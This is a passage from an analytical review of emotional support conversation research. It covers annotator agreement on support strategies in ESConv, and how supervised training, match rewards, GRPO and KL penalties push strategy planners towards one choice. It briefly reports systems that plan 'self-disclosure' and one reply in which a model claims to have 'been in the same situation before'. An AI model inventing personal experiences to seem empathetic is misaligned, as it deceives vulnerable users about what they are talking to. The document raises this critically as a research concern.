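Sometimes supporters understand the conversation in the same way and would still do different things. Cheng and colleagues print the start of an ESConv conversation in which the seeker's friends have begun to joke that the seeker's face is ugly and "as flat as a pan". The seeker sees these friends every day and asks what to do. Three replies follow:

- The human supporter is sure that the seeker is very handsome and thinks the friends could be jealous (Affirmation and Reassurance).
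- MultiESC, the system that Cheng and colleagues built, calls the situation horrible and asks whether the seeker has tried talking to the friends (Question).
- A version of MultiESC that doesn't estimate how the seeker will react expresses understanding and mentions having dealt with many bullies (Self-disclosure).

Each strategy is defensible. Reassurance answers the insult directly, although this supporter has never seen the seeker. Self-disclosure can make someone feel less alone if the experience is real, which a program's can't be. The question could reveal whether the friends know how much they are hurting the seeker. Cheng and colleagues favour exploring the situation early because this fits Hill's procedure. But the seeker has just asked for advice, so another supporter could reasonably begin with a suggestion.

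Better definitions wouldn't settle this, because annotators could all agree that the three replies are reassurance, a question and self-disclosure and still disagree about which one to send. The example shows that several choices can be defensible at the same point, but it doesn't show how often human supporters would differ, because two of the replies come from a model.

### Agreement on what a message does

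Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, measured agreement on a wider range of support behaviours. They showed two language models Reddit posts by people seeking support, one piece at a time, and studied the replies. They described each reply with up to three labels from the Social Support Behavior Code, which psychologists designed for observing support between two people in a relationship. The code separates, for example, advice (something the person could do), teaching (facts or skills) and validation (agreement with the person's view or conduct).

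A third language model labelled the replies, and two people independently labelled samples of them to check its labels. The reported counts suggest that a sample contained only about 120 replies, so small differences between the kappas below mean little.

| Behaviour | Two humans | Model and first human | Model and second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to other help | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Advice | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
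| Empathy | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Teaching | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Situational appraisal | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Encouragement | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Validation | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Agreement between the two people averaged 0.36, below the "fair" band. They agreed fairly well on advice and referral, which usually involve something concrete in the text, such as a recommended action or the mention of a therapist. They agreed much less on emotional support and on reinterpreting the person's situation. For advice, agreement between the two people was 0.62, and the 0.71 figure is agreement between the model and one person.

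The first annotator found validation in 14.8% of replies, the second in 40.7%, and the model in 54.2%. Chance agreement is high because the annotators decide only whether one behaviour is present. If those rates hold for the replies that both people labelled, two annotators labelling at random at those rates would agree 57% of the time, mostly because both would often leave the label off. The kappa of 0.16 for validation then corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 64%, slightly more than the 60% in the ESConv example, where kappa was 0.53.

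The two people also seem to have applied different thresholds. Even if the second had marked every reply the first marked, the difference in their rates would have limited kappa to about 0.40. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much affirmation a reply needs to count as validation.

Star and colleagues suggest that the validation label is intrinsically ambiguous, but their own development work gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains the disagreement. While adapting the codebook, three annotators met twice a week to compare their disagreements and revise the definitions, and their agreement on validation was 0.607. People can apparently learn to share a threshold for applying the label. But the same annotators reached only 0.495 on advice, less than the two people in the later check, so the meetings alone may not explain the difference between the two validation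 figures.

These kappas affect which findings one can rely on. In one of the two models, validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4% of replies as the model's internal estimate of the user's distress increased, while teaching fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. Star and colleagues put more weight on the fall in teaching, partly because the labelling model agreed better with people on that label and partly because the fall also appeared in the second model. This is reasonable, but the kappa between the two people on teaching was only 0.29. A model can agree with each of two people better than they agree with each other if its judgements lie between theirs, so model-human agreement can overstate how much people agree on a label.

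If ESConv's labels follow the same pattern, Providing Suggestions would be fairly reliable and the comforting strategies less so. The comparison is loose because the two schemes define their categories differently and the Reddit study labelled replies written by models. But Affirmation and Reassurance, the closest counterpart to validation, accounts for about a sixth of ESConv's utterances, so disagreement about the threshold for applying that label would affect many rewards.

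### Why Hill's coding systems score higher

Researchers who use Hill's systems to code therapists' speech report much better agreement. *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (Goates-Jones, 2004), a master's thesis that Hill supervised, gives an average kappa of 0.67 for an earlier system in a 1988 study. For the later Helping Skills System, an unpublished study found 0.79, and the thesis itself reports 0.98.

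The way the judges worked explains a good deal of that last figure. Three undergraduates read Hill's textbook, trained for three two-hour sessions and practised until they reached 0.70. For each therapist turn on the videotapes, they then went through three steps:

1. Each judge decided how many separate units the turn contained. The judges compared their answers and settled any differences by discussion.
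2. Each judge assigned one helping skill to every unit, and again they discussed differences until they agreed.
3. Each judge decided which skill was predominant in the turn, followed by a final discussion.

Goates-Jones calculated reliability only for the judges' individual judgements about the predominant skill in a turn. The judges made these after discussing and agreeing on how to divide the turn into units and how to classify each unit. If a turn had only one unit, its predominant skill was therefore already settled. Most of the disagreements that could have lowered the reliability figure had been resolved in those first two steps.

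This is a sensible way to produce a careful final label, since discussion catches slips, makes judges explain their reading, and lets them build shared conventions for borderline cases. But the resulting kappa doesn't measure how often three people would agree if they labelled the turns from scratch. The material was also fairly uniform because the therapists were supposed to rely mainly on open questions, restatements and reflections of feelings, which made up 89% of their turns.

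In Lee's thesis, three undergraduates used a Japanese training manual for a 13-category version of Hill's system. They independently labelled 600 counsellor responses, one per sentence, from transcripts of four sessions by well-known therapists, including Carl Rogers. The judges did not settle their differences before kappa was calculated, and the values for the three pairs were 0.61, 0.63 and 0.71. They had the most trouble with Restatement, Reflection of Feelings, Challenge, Interpretation and Subjective Information. In each of these categories, all three judges had agreed on only 21% to 30% of the responses finally placed there.

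Lee discussed the problems with the judges and found that they tended to confuse Restatement, Reflection of Feelings and Interpretation with one another, and also Challenge, Interpretation and Subjective Information. Lee rewrote vague passages in the manual and added examples. Three new judges then labelled the same transcripts and reached kappas of 0.76, 0.84 and 0.89.

Clearer instructions probably account for much of this improvement. But Lee had revised the manual in response to disagreements about these transcripts, so the second team might have done worse on new ones. Even with the revised manual, unanimous agreement in the five difficult categories was only 51% to 64%. Two of these categories, Restatement and Reflection of Feelings, are also ESConv strategies, and the school conversation contains a sentence that could be either.

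None of these kappas can stand in for the missing one in ESConv, whose supporters had no colleague to consult about a difficult case.

### Recognising a strategy and choosing one

All of the kappas above measure agreement on labels for finished text, but a planner has to choose a strategy before the reply exists. Two experienced supporters might agree perfectly when they label each other's messages and still choose different strategies when a seeker says that their friends are mocking them. They can also choose the same reply and label it differently, as with the question about talking to the manager.

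To measure disagreement about which strategy to use, researchers would need to give several supporters the same unfinished conversation and ask each one independently what they would do next. None of the studies in this section did that, though two come close enough to be useful.

Goates-Jones examined how 13 therapists responded to 26 clients. Coders classified what each client had just said as an account of events, a description of feelings, or an attempt to make sense of either. The therapists did not use significantly different skills for the three kinds of statement, even though all the therapists came from one doctoral programme and had trained in Hill's model. This fits the idea that several skills are acceptable at many points in a conversation, but it is weak evidence because the three categories leave out most of what a therapist hears and no two therapists responded to the same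 client.

Hu and colleagues asked ten language models to predict which strategy the therapist would use, from a list of ten for couples or eight for families. On average, a model's first choice matched the recorded strategy 31.9% of the time. The models may have been bad at the task, or the therapist may have had several good options. Each turn has only one recorded choice, so we can't separate these explanations from this result.

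A study with several supporters would estimate the label distribution, the share of competent supporters who would choose each strategy in a given context. Suppose that half of them would reflect the seeker's feelings, 30% would ask a question and 20% would offer reassurance. The chance that two picked at random would agree is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. If choices split in these proportions throughout a dataset, but the most popular strategy varied from point to point and the overall frequencies matched the table at the start of this section, kappa would be about 0.27. An annotation team would normally take that as a sign of poor labels, even though every supporter had made a competent choice and labelled it correctly.

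Such a study would also have to separate disagreement about what to call a strategy from disagreement about which strategy to use. The supporters could each choose a strategy, write a reply, and then label one another's replies without seeing the original labels. If they agreed on how to label the replies but had chosen different strategies, their disagreement would be about how to help.

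## Training a planner to reproduce the annotated strategy

For each supporter message, ESConv records the strategy one supporter chose, but not what other supporters would have chosen at that point. Supervised training and match rewards both push a planner towards the recorded choice. Researchers usually test both by measuring how often the planner chooses the reference label in conversations kept out of training. The best systems do so about a third of the time.

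### Predicting the next label

*EmoDynamiX* (Wan, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) presents a planner that only predicts the next strategy. Its inputs are the last five messages and a graph that links the supporter's earlier strategies to estimates of the seeker's emotions. The estimates are mixtures, so frustration can appear as moderate sadness with a little anger. Training gives more weight to errors on rare strategies, so the planner can't do well by ignoring them.

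Wan and colleagues report F1 scores, because accuracy flatters a planner that mostly picks common labels. For one strategy, precision is the share of the planner's uses that match the label, and recall is the share of the labelled occurrences that the planner finds. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight strategies. A planner that always chose Question would be right for about 21% of ESConv's utterances, but its macro F1 would be about 4%, because it would score zero on the other seven strategies. EmoDynamiX reached a macro F1 of 27.7%. LLaMA3-8B, a general language model, reached 25.9% after further training on the same labels, and a 2023 version of ChatGPT given written instructions reached 18.1%.

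EmoDynamiX often predicted Providing Suggestions where the supporter had reflected feelings, shared something about themselves or offered reassurance. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies might have worked in the same context, and that they had no way to have people judge a strategy before the reply was generated. Some of the predictions counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable.

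General language models have a cruder problem. They overuse one or two strategies. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, gave each strategy a preference score. A strategy's score rises when the model picks it instead of the labelled strategy, and falls when it is the labelled strategy but the model picks another. The eight scores average 1, and their standard deviation is the model's preference bias. The bias is 0 when all eight scores are equal and reaches its maximum, about 2.65, when all the preference is on one strategy.

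When Kang and colleagues had ChatGPT criticise and revise its own answers, its bias rose from 1.38 to 1.53 and its macro F1 fell from 13.5% to 12.4%. When they instead gave it strategies chosen by a separate planner, trained on equal numbers of examples of each strategy, its bias fell to 0.36 and its macro F1 rose to 21.1%.

Three annotators also rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied a seeker would be with the replies. ChatGPT's replies scored below 3 in 16.7% of cases when it chose its own strategy, 8.0% when the planner chose, and 3.8% when ChatGPT received the reference label, which records the ESConv supporter's choice. This is evidence in favour of the labels, but the comparison is with ChatGPT's own lopsided choices, so it does not show that the label works better than another sensible strategy.

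Supervised planners are still in use. *ESCA* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict the ESConv label from the conversation and four estimates of the seeker's state: emotional intensity, trust in the supporter, readiness to change, and the kind of message the seeker has just sent. It uses reinforcement learning only for the component that prepares the language model's prompt. A language-model judge scored each reply 1 if it carried out the chosen strategy well, 0.5 if it did so poorly, and 0 if it did not follow the strategy.

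That division of labour is sensible, because it is easier to judge whether a message makes a suggestion than whether a suggestion was the right response. Adding the state estimates raised success with simulated seekers from 37.3% to 44.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 47.4%. Li and colleagues don't report how often the planner matches the labels. They propose future work that trains the planner with rewards based on changes in the seeker's state.

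### CARE's all-or-nothing reward

CARE applies reinforcement learning to the choice of strategy itself. A single language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, both plans and writes. Before each reply it writes a chain of reasoning in four parts:

1. **Context:** what has happened, such as a pile of deadlines.
2. **Cognition:** how the seeker interprets it, such as "I am not competent enough".
3. **Emotion:** what the seeker feels as a result, such as anxiety.
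4. **Support Plan:** the strategy the reply will use.

The strategy reward from the first section is one of three checks, and Zhu and colleagues combine them so that failing any one gives zero:

reward = format × order × strategy

The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the reply are inside the right tags. The order reward is 1 if the reasoning chain has all four parts in the right sequence. The strategy reward is 1 if the plan includes the reference label.

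Suppose the label is Affirmation and Reassurance. A chain gets a reward of 1 if its four parts are in order and its strategy is reassurance, even if it describes the seeker's state wrongly. It gets 0 if its strategy is to reflect the seeker's feelings, however perceptive its description, or if its strategy is reassurance but Emotion comes before Cognition. The wording of the reply doesn't affect the reward.

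An all-or-nothing rule helps because it gives the model no partial reward for tidy formatting. The supervised stage has already taught the format, so most differences in reward between answers to the same conversation probably come from the strategy check.

Some labels also suit a human supporter better than a program. If the reference label is Self-disclosure, the model earns the reward only by planning to share an experience, which it can't have had. Wan and colleagues warn that such human-like behaviour conflicts with ethical recommendations and may need restricting in real applications. The problem also arises without match rewards. Li and colleagues print a reply in which their system tells someone about to lose their job that it has "been in the same situation before", and they describe this reply as more empathetic than the other systems' replies.

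### The hard cases

To teach CARE its reasoning format, Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write reasoning chains for the ESConv training conversations. They discarded any chain whose Support Plan disagreed with the reference label. Of the 12,759 training examples, 8,186 (64%) had a usable chain and went into supervised training. They called the other 4,573 "hard cases" and used only these for reinforcement learning.

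An example could become a hard case for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1 may have left out one of the four parts, misjudged a conversation in which most trained supporters would have agreed with the label, or chosen another defensible strategy. The ESConv supporter may also have picked a strategy name that did not fit the message. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many examples failed for each reason, so readers cannot calculate the share of contested labels.

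In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, a later paper by the same team, DeepSeek-R1 chose strategies from the conversation alone and matched the full recorded list in only 12.85% of turns. The team also gave four models the supporter's actual reply and its label, and asked them to explain the choice. This produced 51,035 reasoning chains for 12,759 examples, one fewer than four per example would give.

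CARE's 64% lies between these results. DeepSeek-R1 may have seen the reply but not the label, or had several attempts. If it saw the reply, many hard cases could be messages recognised as a different strategy from the one intended, like the sentence in the school conversation that fits both Restatement and Reflection of Feelings.

The filter could therefore give doubtful labels disproportionate influence. If most supporters would reject 15% of the training labels, and 70% of those failed the filter, about 1,340 doubtful labels would make up 29% of the hard cases, compared with 7% of the supervised examples. The 15% and 70% are invented, but any filter that removes disagreement with the label will tend to have this effect.

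CARE appears to sample six answers per conversation. If none of them matches the label, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so a label that the model never produces has no influence, which limits the damage from bad labels. But if only one answer matches, it gets an advantage of +2.24, compared with +0.45 for each match when five of the six match. GRPO therefore reinforces rare matches more strongly, which adds to the damage when the label reflects a supporter's mistake rather than a subtle choice worth learning.

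Training on hard cases works well in mathematics, where a problem that a model usually fails still has a correct answer. In ESConv, however, a model's disagreement with a label is some evidence that the label is questionable. Zhu and colleagues could have asked experienced supporters to review a sample of the 4,573 cases before treating their labels as correct.

### What reinforcement learning added to CARE

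A model trained on ESConv without reasoning matched 26.36% of the test labels. Supervised training with the reasoning chains raised this to 28.64%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 30.29%. Always choosing the Question strategy would score about 21% on the whole dataset, so the finished system is about nine percentage points better than a planner that ignores the conversation. No planner should be expected to reach 100%, since competent supporters would not all choose the same strategy.

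Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.65 of those nine points. If the test conversations contain as many labelled messages as the training conversations, 1.65 points is roughly 45 extra matches in 2,700. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or close to zero. They also don't break down the results by strategy, so it is unclear whether CARE improved on the rarer strategies or became better at guessing the common ones.

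Removing all four parts of the reasoning lowered accuracy from 30.29% to 26.32%. Removing only the Emotion part lowered it to 30.12%, and removing only Cognition lowered it to 30.09%. Writing out some reasoning evidently helps the model match the labels, but stating what the seeker feels makes almost no difference as long as the other parts remain.

The human comparison looks much more impressive. Three annotators with PhD-level expertise in psychology compared replies to the same 100 test cases. They preferred CARE's replies to the plain ESConv model's 84.33% of the time. CARE also won 91.33% of comparisons with a model trained on AugESC, an enlarged version of ESConv, and 68.42% with a model trained on ExTES. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.68.

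These results favour CARE as a whole, but provide little evidence about its match reward. Zhu and colleagues did not include the version of CARE without reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reasoning chains. CARE's label accuracy was also only four points higher than the plain ESConv model's. On 100 cases that is about four more matches, far too few to explain why CARE won 84% of the comparisons. The annotators must have preferred something else about its replies, such as their wording or how well they fitted the seeker's situation.

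The case study shows why the reference reply is an awkward standard. A seeker has been out of work for months, relies on two friends for rent money, suspects that people have been talking about them, and feels like an outcast. The ESConv supporter answers that somebody would have spoken up if there were a major problem, and advises the seeker to worry less and focus on finding a job. Zhu and colleagues fault this reply for playing down the concern too early and offering little validation.

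The reply printed for CARE matches the supporter's almost word for word. Zhu and colleagues praise it for challenging a distorted belief and giving hope. Their discussion also quotes CARE as saying "I do not think that is true", which does not appear in the printed reply, so they may have pasted the wrong text into the figure. If the figure is right, they have criticised and praised nearly the same answer, and such a close copy of a test reply would suggest that the model had seen the conversation before. Either way, the example is no evidence that CARE improved on the supporter.

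Their criticism of the reference reply is reasonable, though, and it concerns the delivery more than the strategy. Reassurance might have helped this seeker if the supporter had first acknowledged how lonely the situation was. A match reward would give reassurance full credit with or without that acknowledgment.

### Rewarding accuracy and variety

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test of the method in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*. They trained two language models on ESConv labels, then trained them further with GRPO, using a simple reward for correct format and a matching strategy. Macro F1 rose from 22.1% to 26.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 21.8% to 22.7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Because macro F1 counts all eight strategies equally, the larger gain is hard to explain as a shift towards the most common labels.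 A match reward can therefore teach a planner something about when to use a strategy, although one model benefited much more than the other.

It did little for preference bias, which moved from 1.79 to 1.73 for Qwen and from 1.30 to 1.27 for LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a second reward that also depends on how varied the model's choices are. The model answers each conversation ten times. The reward starts with the share of answers that match the label, and then adds a term based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the eight strategies:

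- If at least one answer matches, the added term is 1 − entropy / log 8, which is highest when all the answers agree.
- If no answer matches, the added term is entropy / log 8, which is highest when the answers are spread out.

Suppose six answers choose Question and four choose Reflection of Feelings. If the label is Question, the reward is 0.6 + 0.68, or 1.28, and the model could raise it to 2 by always choosing Question. If the label is Affirmation and Reassurance, the same ten answers earn 0.32, and the model can raise the reward by trying other strategies. (A further small penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.)

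The rule for unmatched cases is useful because it addresses groups that provide no training signal. The rule for matched cases is more questionable, because a model that divides its answers between two good strategies gets a higher reward by dropping one of them.

With this reward, Qwen's bias fell to 1.12, while its macro F1 stayed at about 26%. Annotators compared replies from the new model and the plain GRPO model on 50 dialogue samples, and found the new model's more satisfying in 41% of cases and less satisfying in 25%. Kang and colleagues obtained a much lower bias of 0.36 on the same test set by training on equal numbers of examples of each strategy. Balancing the examples is simpler than designing a new reward, but Kang's planner had a lower macro F1.

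### Partial credit for lists of strategies

Between a sixth and a fifth of ESConv's turns use several strategies, so a reward for a single strategy doesn't fit them. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* describes two systems that can produce several strategies per turn. All-in-One writes the whole turn at once, with a strategy before each part. One-by-One writes one strategy and its message, then decides whether to continue or let the seeker reply.

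If the format is correct, All-in-One's reward is the Levenshtein ratio from the previous section, 1 − (number of edits between the two lists / length of the longer list). The table shows this calculation for a turn labelled Self-disclosure, Affirmation and Reassurance, Question.

| List the model produces | Edits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure, Affirmation and Reassurance, Question | 0 | 1.00 |
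| The same three, followed by Providing Suggestions | 1 | 0.75 |
| Affirmation and Reassurance, Question | 1 | 0.67 |
| Question, Affirmation and Reassurance, Self-disclosure | 2 | 0.33 |
| Question | 2 | 0.33 |
| Reflection of Feelings, Providing Suggestions | 3 | 0.00 |

This is fairer than all-or-nothing scoring, because a model that misses only the opening disclosure still gets most of the credit. But the ratio treats order as strictly as content, so listing all three strategies in reverse scores no higher than listing only the question. Order does matter in support, since a question at the end of a turn invites the seeker to answer, but this penalty seems harsh.

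The ratio does prevent the model from gaining by listing two strategies when only one is right. Suppose the recorded turn has one strategy, either Question or Affirmation and Reassurance. Listing both earns 0.5 whichever is right, while listing only the more likely one earns at least 0.5 on average.

One-by-One produces a single strategy at each step, so its ratio can only be 0 or 1, as in an ordinary match reward. The model gets another point if its decision to stop or continue agrees with the dataset. Stopping is correct at about 84% of the steps in the training data, so a model could choose a strategy that doesn't match and still usually get half of the maximum reward by stopping. But GRPO compares answers to the same conversation with each other, so a point that every answer gets doesn't affect their advantages.

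| System | Exact match with the recorded list | Average Levenshtein ratio | Success with simulated seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-strategy model | 25.21% | 28.28% | 13.85% |
| All-in-One with reasoning | 29.72% | 34.92% | 32.31% |
| All-in-One with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 29.97% | 36.22% | 34.62% |
| One-by-One with reasoning | 29.55% | 34.30% | 26.15% |
| One-by-One with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 33.53% | 37.97% | 40.00% |
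| GPT-5, prompted | 0.67% | 12.26% | 0.00% |

For One-by-One, reinforcement learning increased exact match by four percentage points, more than twice the gain in CARE's accuracy. This stage used all 12,759 training examples, not just the hard cases, but it also sampled more answers per conversation and started from a different model, so the choice of examples may not explain the larger gain. Exact match rose from 35.46% to 38.24% on turns with one strategy and from 4.24% to 13.36% on turns with several. Turns with several strategies make up less than a fifth of the test set but account for over 40% of the overall gain.

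All-in-One benefited much less. Its exact match hardly changed overall and fell slightly on turns with one strategy, from 35.17% to 34.42%. After reinforcement learning, both systems used several strategies in only about 8% of turns, while the human supporters in the test set did so in 18.9%.

### The test with simulated seekers

The success rates in the last column don't depend on strategy labels, so they may be more informative than exact match. GPT-5 plays a seeker, using the emotion, problem and situation recorded for an ESConv conversation. After each turn, GPT-5 also judges whether the seeker feels worse, the same or better, or whether the problem has been solved. The test samples ten of these verdicts and averages their scores. A conversation succeeds once the average passes a threshold, and fails if this doesn't happen within ten turns.

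Reinforcement learning raised One-by-One's success rate from 26.15% to 40.00%, or from 34 to 52 of the 130 conversations. This is a substantial gain with the reasoning method unchanged, and it is the strongest result in this work for the match reward. All-in-One went from 42 successful conversations to 45, a difference that could easily be chance.

One-by-One also used more strategies per turn after reinforcement learning, which may have improved the judge's verdicts regardless of which strategies it chose. The average number of strategies per conversation divided by the average number of turns rose from about 1.03 to 1.22. A system that fits more support into each turn has more chances to get a favourable verdict within ten turns. A fair comparison would give both versions the same number of strategies per turn.

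GPT-5 itself, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model all scored 0% as the supporter. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies* takes this as a sign that emotional support is difficult without specialised training, but the one failed conversation it prints suggests another explanation. In that conversation, a seeker is worried about two close friends who have fallen out, and DeepSeek-R1 helps the seeker write a script for setting boundaries. The simulated seeker later reports speaking to both friends, who have agreed to talk directly, and feels relieved, though still nervous.

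The judge scored each of the last seven turns at 0.5, and the conversation still counted as a failure. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) uses the same four verdicts on ESConv, with a score of 0.5 for feeling somewhat better and 1 for a solved problem, but counts an average of 0.5 or more as success. Under that rule, DeepSeek-R1 would have succeeded on the fourth turn. The 0% is therefore probably due largely to a strict threshold, and doesn't show that GPT-5 never helps. Success rates from different studies, including the 47.4% for ESCA, are comparable only if the studies use the same judge and threshold.

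Three professional annotators also ranked complete conversations in which GPT-5 played the seeker. In 50 cases, they compared the single-strategy model with the finished versions of the two list-producing systems, giving 1 to the best and 3 to the worst. The average overall ranks were 2.34 for the single-strategy model, 2.00 for One-by-One and 1.66 for All-in-One. Unlike the single-strategy model, both finished systems use reasoning, reinforcement learning and multiple strategies, so the ranking can't show what each of these contributed.

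The annotators preferred All-in-One to One-by-One, although One-by-One had the better exact match and the higher simulated success rate. A developer who chose the system that best reproduced the labels would therefore have picked the one the annotators liked less. Their preference was clearest on the quality of suggestions, where All-in-One had an average rank of 1.62 and One-by-One had 1.98.

### Label matching and human ratings

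In *ESC-Skills*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) also compare label matching with judged quality. They gave general language models written guidance on how to support people in particular states. They drew this guidance from recorded conversations and revised it through tests with simulated seekers. Three annotators then rated replies to 100 turns from ESConv.

| Model | Label accuracy | Overall human rating (1–5) |
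|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 11.50% | 4.11 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus with guidance | 23.56% | 4.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.14% | 4.21 |
| GPT-5.4 with guidance | 18.17% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.99% | 3.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with guidance | 20.74% | 3.91 |

Guidance raised both accuracy and the average rating for all three models, but the two did not rise in proportion. Qwen's accuracy doubled while its rating rose by only 0.11, whereas Haiku's rating rose by 0.44 with a much smaller improvement in accuracy. Qwen without guidance matched the fewest labels of all six systems, yet it was rated higher than Haiku with guidance. All three models without guidance matched fewer labels than would be expected of a planner that always answers Question, yet two of them averaged above 4 out of 5.

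Closer imitation of ESConv can accompany worse results with simulated seekers. An early version of the guidance, which the team had not yet revised through simulated conversations, brought Qwen's replies slightly closer to the ESConv supporters' wording on two measures of overlap. But Qwen's average emotional score with simulated seekers fell from 66.4 to 61.1. The team suspects that rigid patterns in the guidance left the model less able to adapt as a seeker's feelings changed.

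## Rewards when several strategies are defensible

A planner that matches a third of ESConv's labels may be good or bad, depending on how competent supporters' choices would divide among the strategies at each point in the dialogue. This label distribution also determines what a planner learns when it is rewarded for matching labels.

Suppose a seeker writes that they have failed an exam again and have told nobody. Suppose also that 40% of competent supporters would reflect the seeker's feelings, 30% would ask a question, and 30% would offer affirmation and reassurance. Call these shares *q*. Assume for now that the dataset's label is drawn at random according to *q*, so it is Reflection of Feelings with probability 0.4 and each of the other two with probability 0.3.

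### What a match reward teaches

The chance that the planner's choice and the label are both strategy *a* is π(*a*) × *q*(*a*), so adding up over the strategies gives:

expected reward = Σ π(*a*) × *q*(*a*)

This is an average of the shares in *q*, with weights set by the planner, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest share. A planner that always reflects feelings scores 0.40, while one that varies its choices exactly as competent supporters do scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.34. The reward is therefore higher for a planner that has dropped two good options than for one that copies good practice.

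Supervised training on the same labels has a different optimum. It minimizes the average cross-entropy, −Σ *q*(*a*) × log π(*a*), which is lowest when π equals *q*. If a planner gave Question zero probability, its loss would be infinite whenever the label was Question, so supervised training keeps all three strategies in use.

In practice, each ESConv conversation happened only once, so the data contain just one strategy label for each point in it. The averaging happens across similar conversations that the planner treats alike. A large model could memorise the label of each training conversation, but that would not help it with a new one.

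GRPO gives rare matches a larger boost, so it does not maximise the average exactly. With very large groups, this effect alone would keep the planner's probabilities at 0.8 for Reflection and 0.1 for each of the others. With groups of six, the less common strategies are often missing, and the planner still ends up always choosing Reflection.

Choosing the strategy most supporters would use seems reasonable for a single turn, provided that popular choices are also good ones. But the planner applies the same rule at every turn, so a strategy with a consistent lead, however narrow, would be chosen every time. If a quarter of supporters would choose Restatement at every point in a conversation, and another strategy always came first, the best planner under a match reward would never restate anything. If reflecting feelings were usually the most popular choice, a seeker who dislikes having their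 feelings named would get little else.

### How much a penalty helps

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the policy the planner had before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, Σ π(*a*) × log(π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)), where π₀ is the earlier policy. A weight β sets how much the distance counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

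π(*a*) is proportional to π₀(*a*) × exp(reward(*a*) / β)

Suppose supervised training worked perfectly, so that π₀ equals *q*, and β is 0.1. Reflection has an expected reward of 0.4 and the other two strategies have 0.3 each. The penalised optimum multiplies Reflection's odds against each alternative by exp((0.4 − 0.3) / 0.1), or 2.72. Those odds rise from 1.33 to 3.62, so Reflection's probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.64 and each alternative's falls from 0.3 to about 0.18.

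| Policy (Reflection, Question, Affirmation) | Expected match reward | Reward minus penalty, β = 0.1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reflect (1, 0, 0) | 0.400 | 0.308 | infinite |
| Copy *q* (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.340 | 0.340 | 1.09 |
| Best under the penalty (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) | 0.364 | 0.352 | 1.21 |

The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the planner would reflect 42% of the time, close to the supporters' 40%, but at β = 0.02 it would reflect 99% of the time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero if it was above zero under the earlier policy, and presents this as protection against collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be very small. At β = 0.02, this seeker would get a question about once in 200 attempts.

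The penalty is also one-sided. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this form of KL divergence penalises a policy for producing outputs that were unlikely under the earlier policy, but not for dropping valid outputs. In the example, dropping both Question and Affirmation adds a penalty of only 0.09 at a weight of 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not change. On that view, tuning β sets how far the planner moves towards a single answer, and the match reward does not identify the right distance.

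### The highest accuracy a planner could reach

A planner matches the most labels, on average, by picking the most popular strategy in each context. The accuracy ceiling of a test set is therefore the largest share in *q*, averaged over its contexts. If every context were like the failed exam, the ceiling would be 40%. If half were like it and 90% of supporters chose the same strategy in each of the others, the ceiling would be 65%.

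This is why an accuracy of 30%, roughly CARE's result, is hard to judge. If the ceiling is 40%, the planner has achieved three quarters of what is possible, but if it is 80%, the planner has achieved less than half and better training could help a great deal. Nobody can calculate the ceiling from ESConv, because it has only one label per utterance. One planner matched 38% of the labels on turns with a single strategy, so the ceiling for those turns is probably at least 38%.

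A fairly cheap study could narrow the range. Two competent supporters would independently choose a strategy at each of several hundred points. If they agreed on a share *A* of them, the ceiling for labels drawn from such supporters must lie between *A* and the square root of *A*. In the exam example, two supporters would agree 34% of the time, so the ceiling is between 34% and 58%.

The same example shows that comparing planners with people by how often they match the label can be misleading. A competent supporter who took the test would match the label 34% of the time on average, while a planner that always reflected would match it 40% of the time. The planner would appear better only because it was more predictable.

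### Why whole conversations fare worse

An ESConv conversation has about 14 supporter messages. Suppose two supporters would agree on the strategy at 60% of turns, which is generous given the figures above. If agreement at each turn were independent, they would agree on about eight turns in a typical conversation, but the chance of agreeing on all 14 would be 0.6¹⁴, or 0.08%. A reward for reproducing the recorded sequence would be zero for more than 999 in 1,000 equally good conversations.

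Turns are also not independent, because each strategy the supporter chooses can change what the student says next. If the supporter in the school conversation had begun with another question instead of praise, the student might have brought up the final exams straight away. The next recorded label would then come from a different conversation. With 60% agreement per turn, a second supporter would match the recorded sequence for five turns only 8% of the time.

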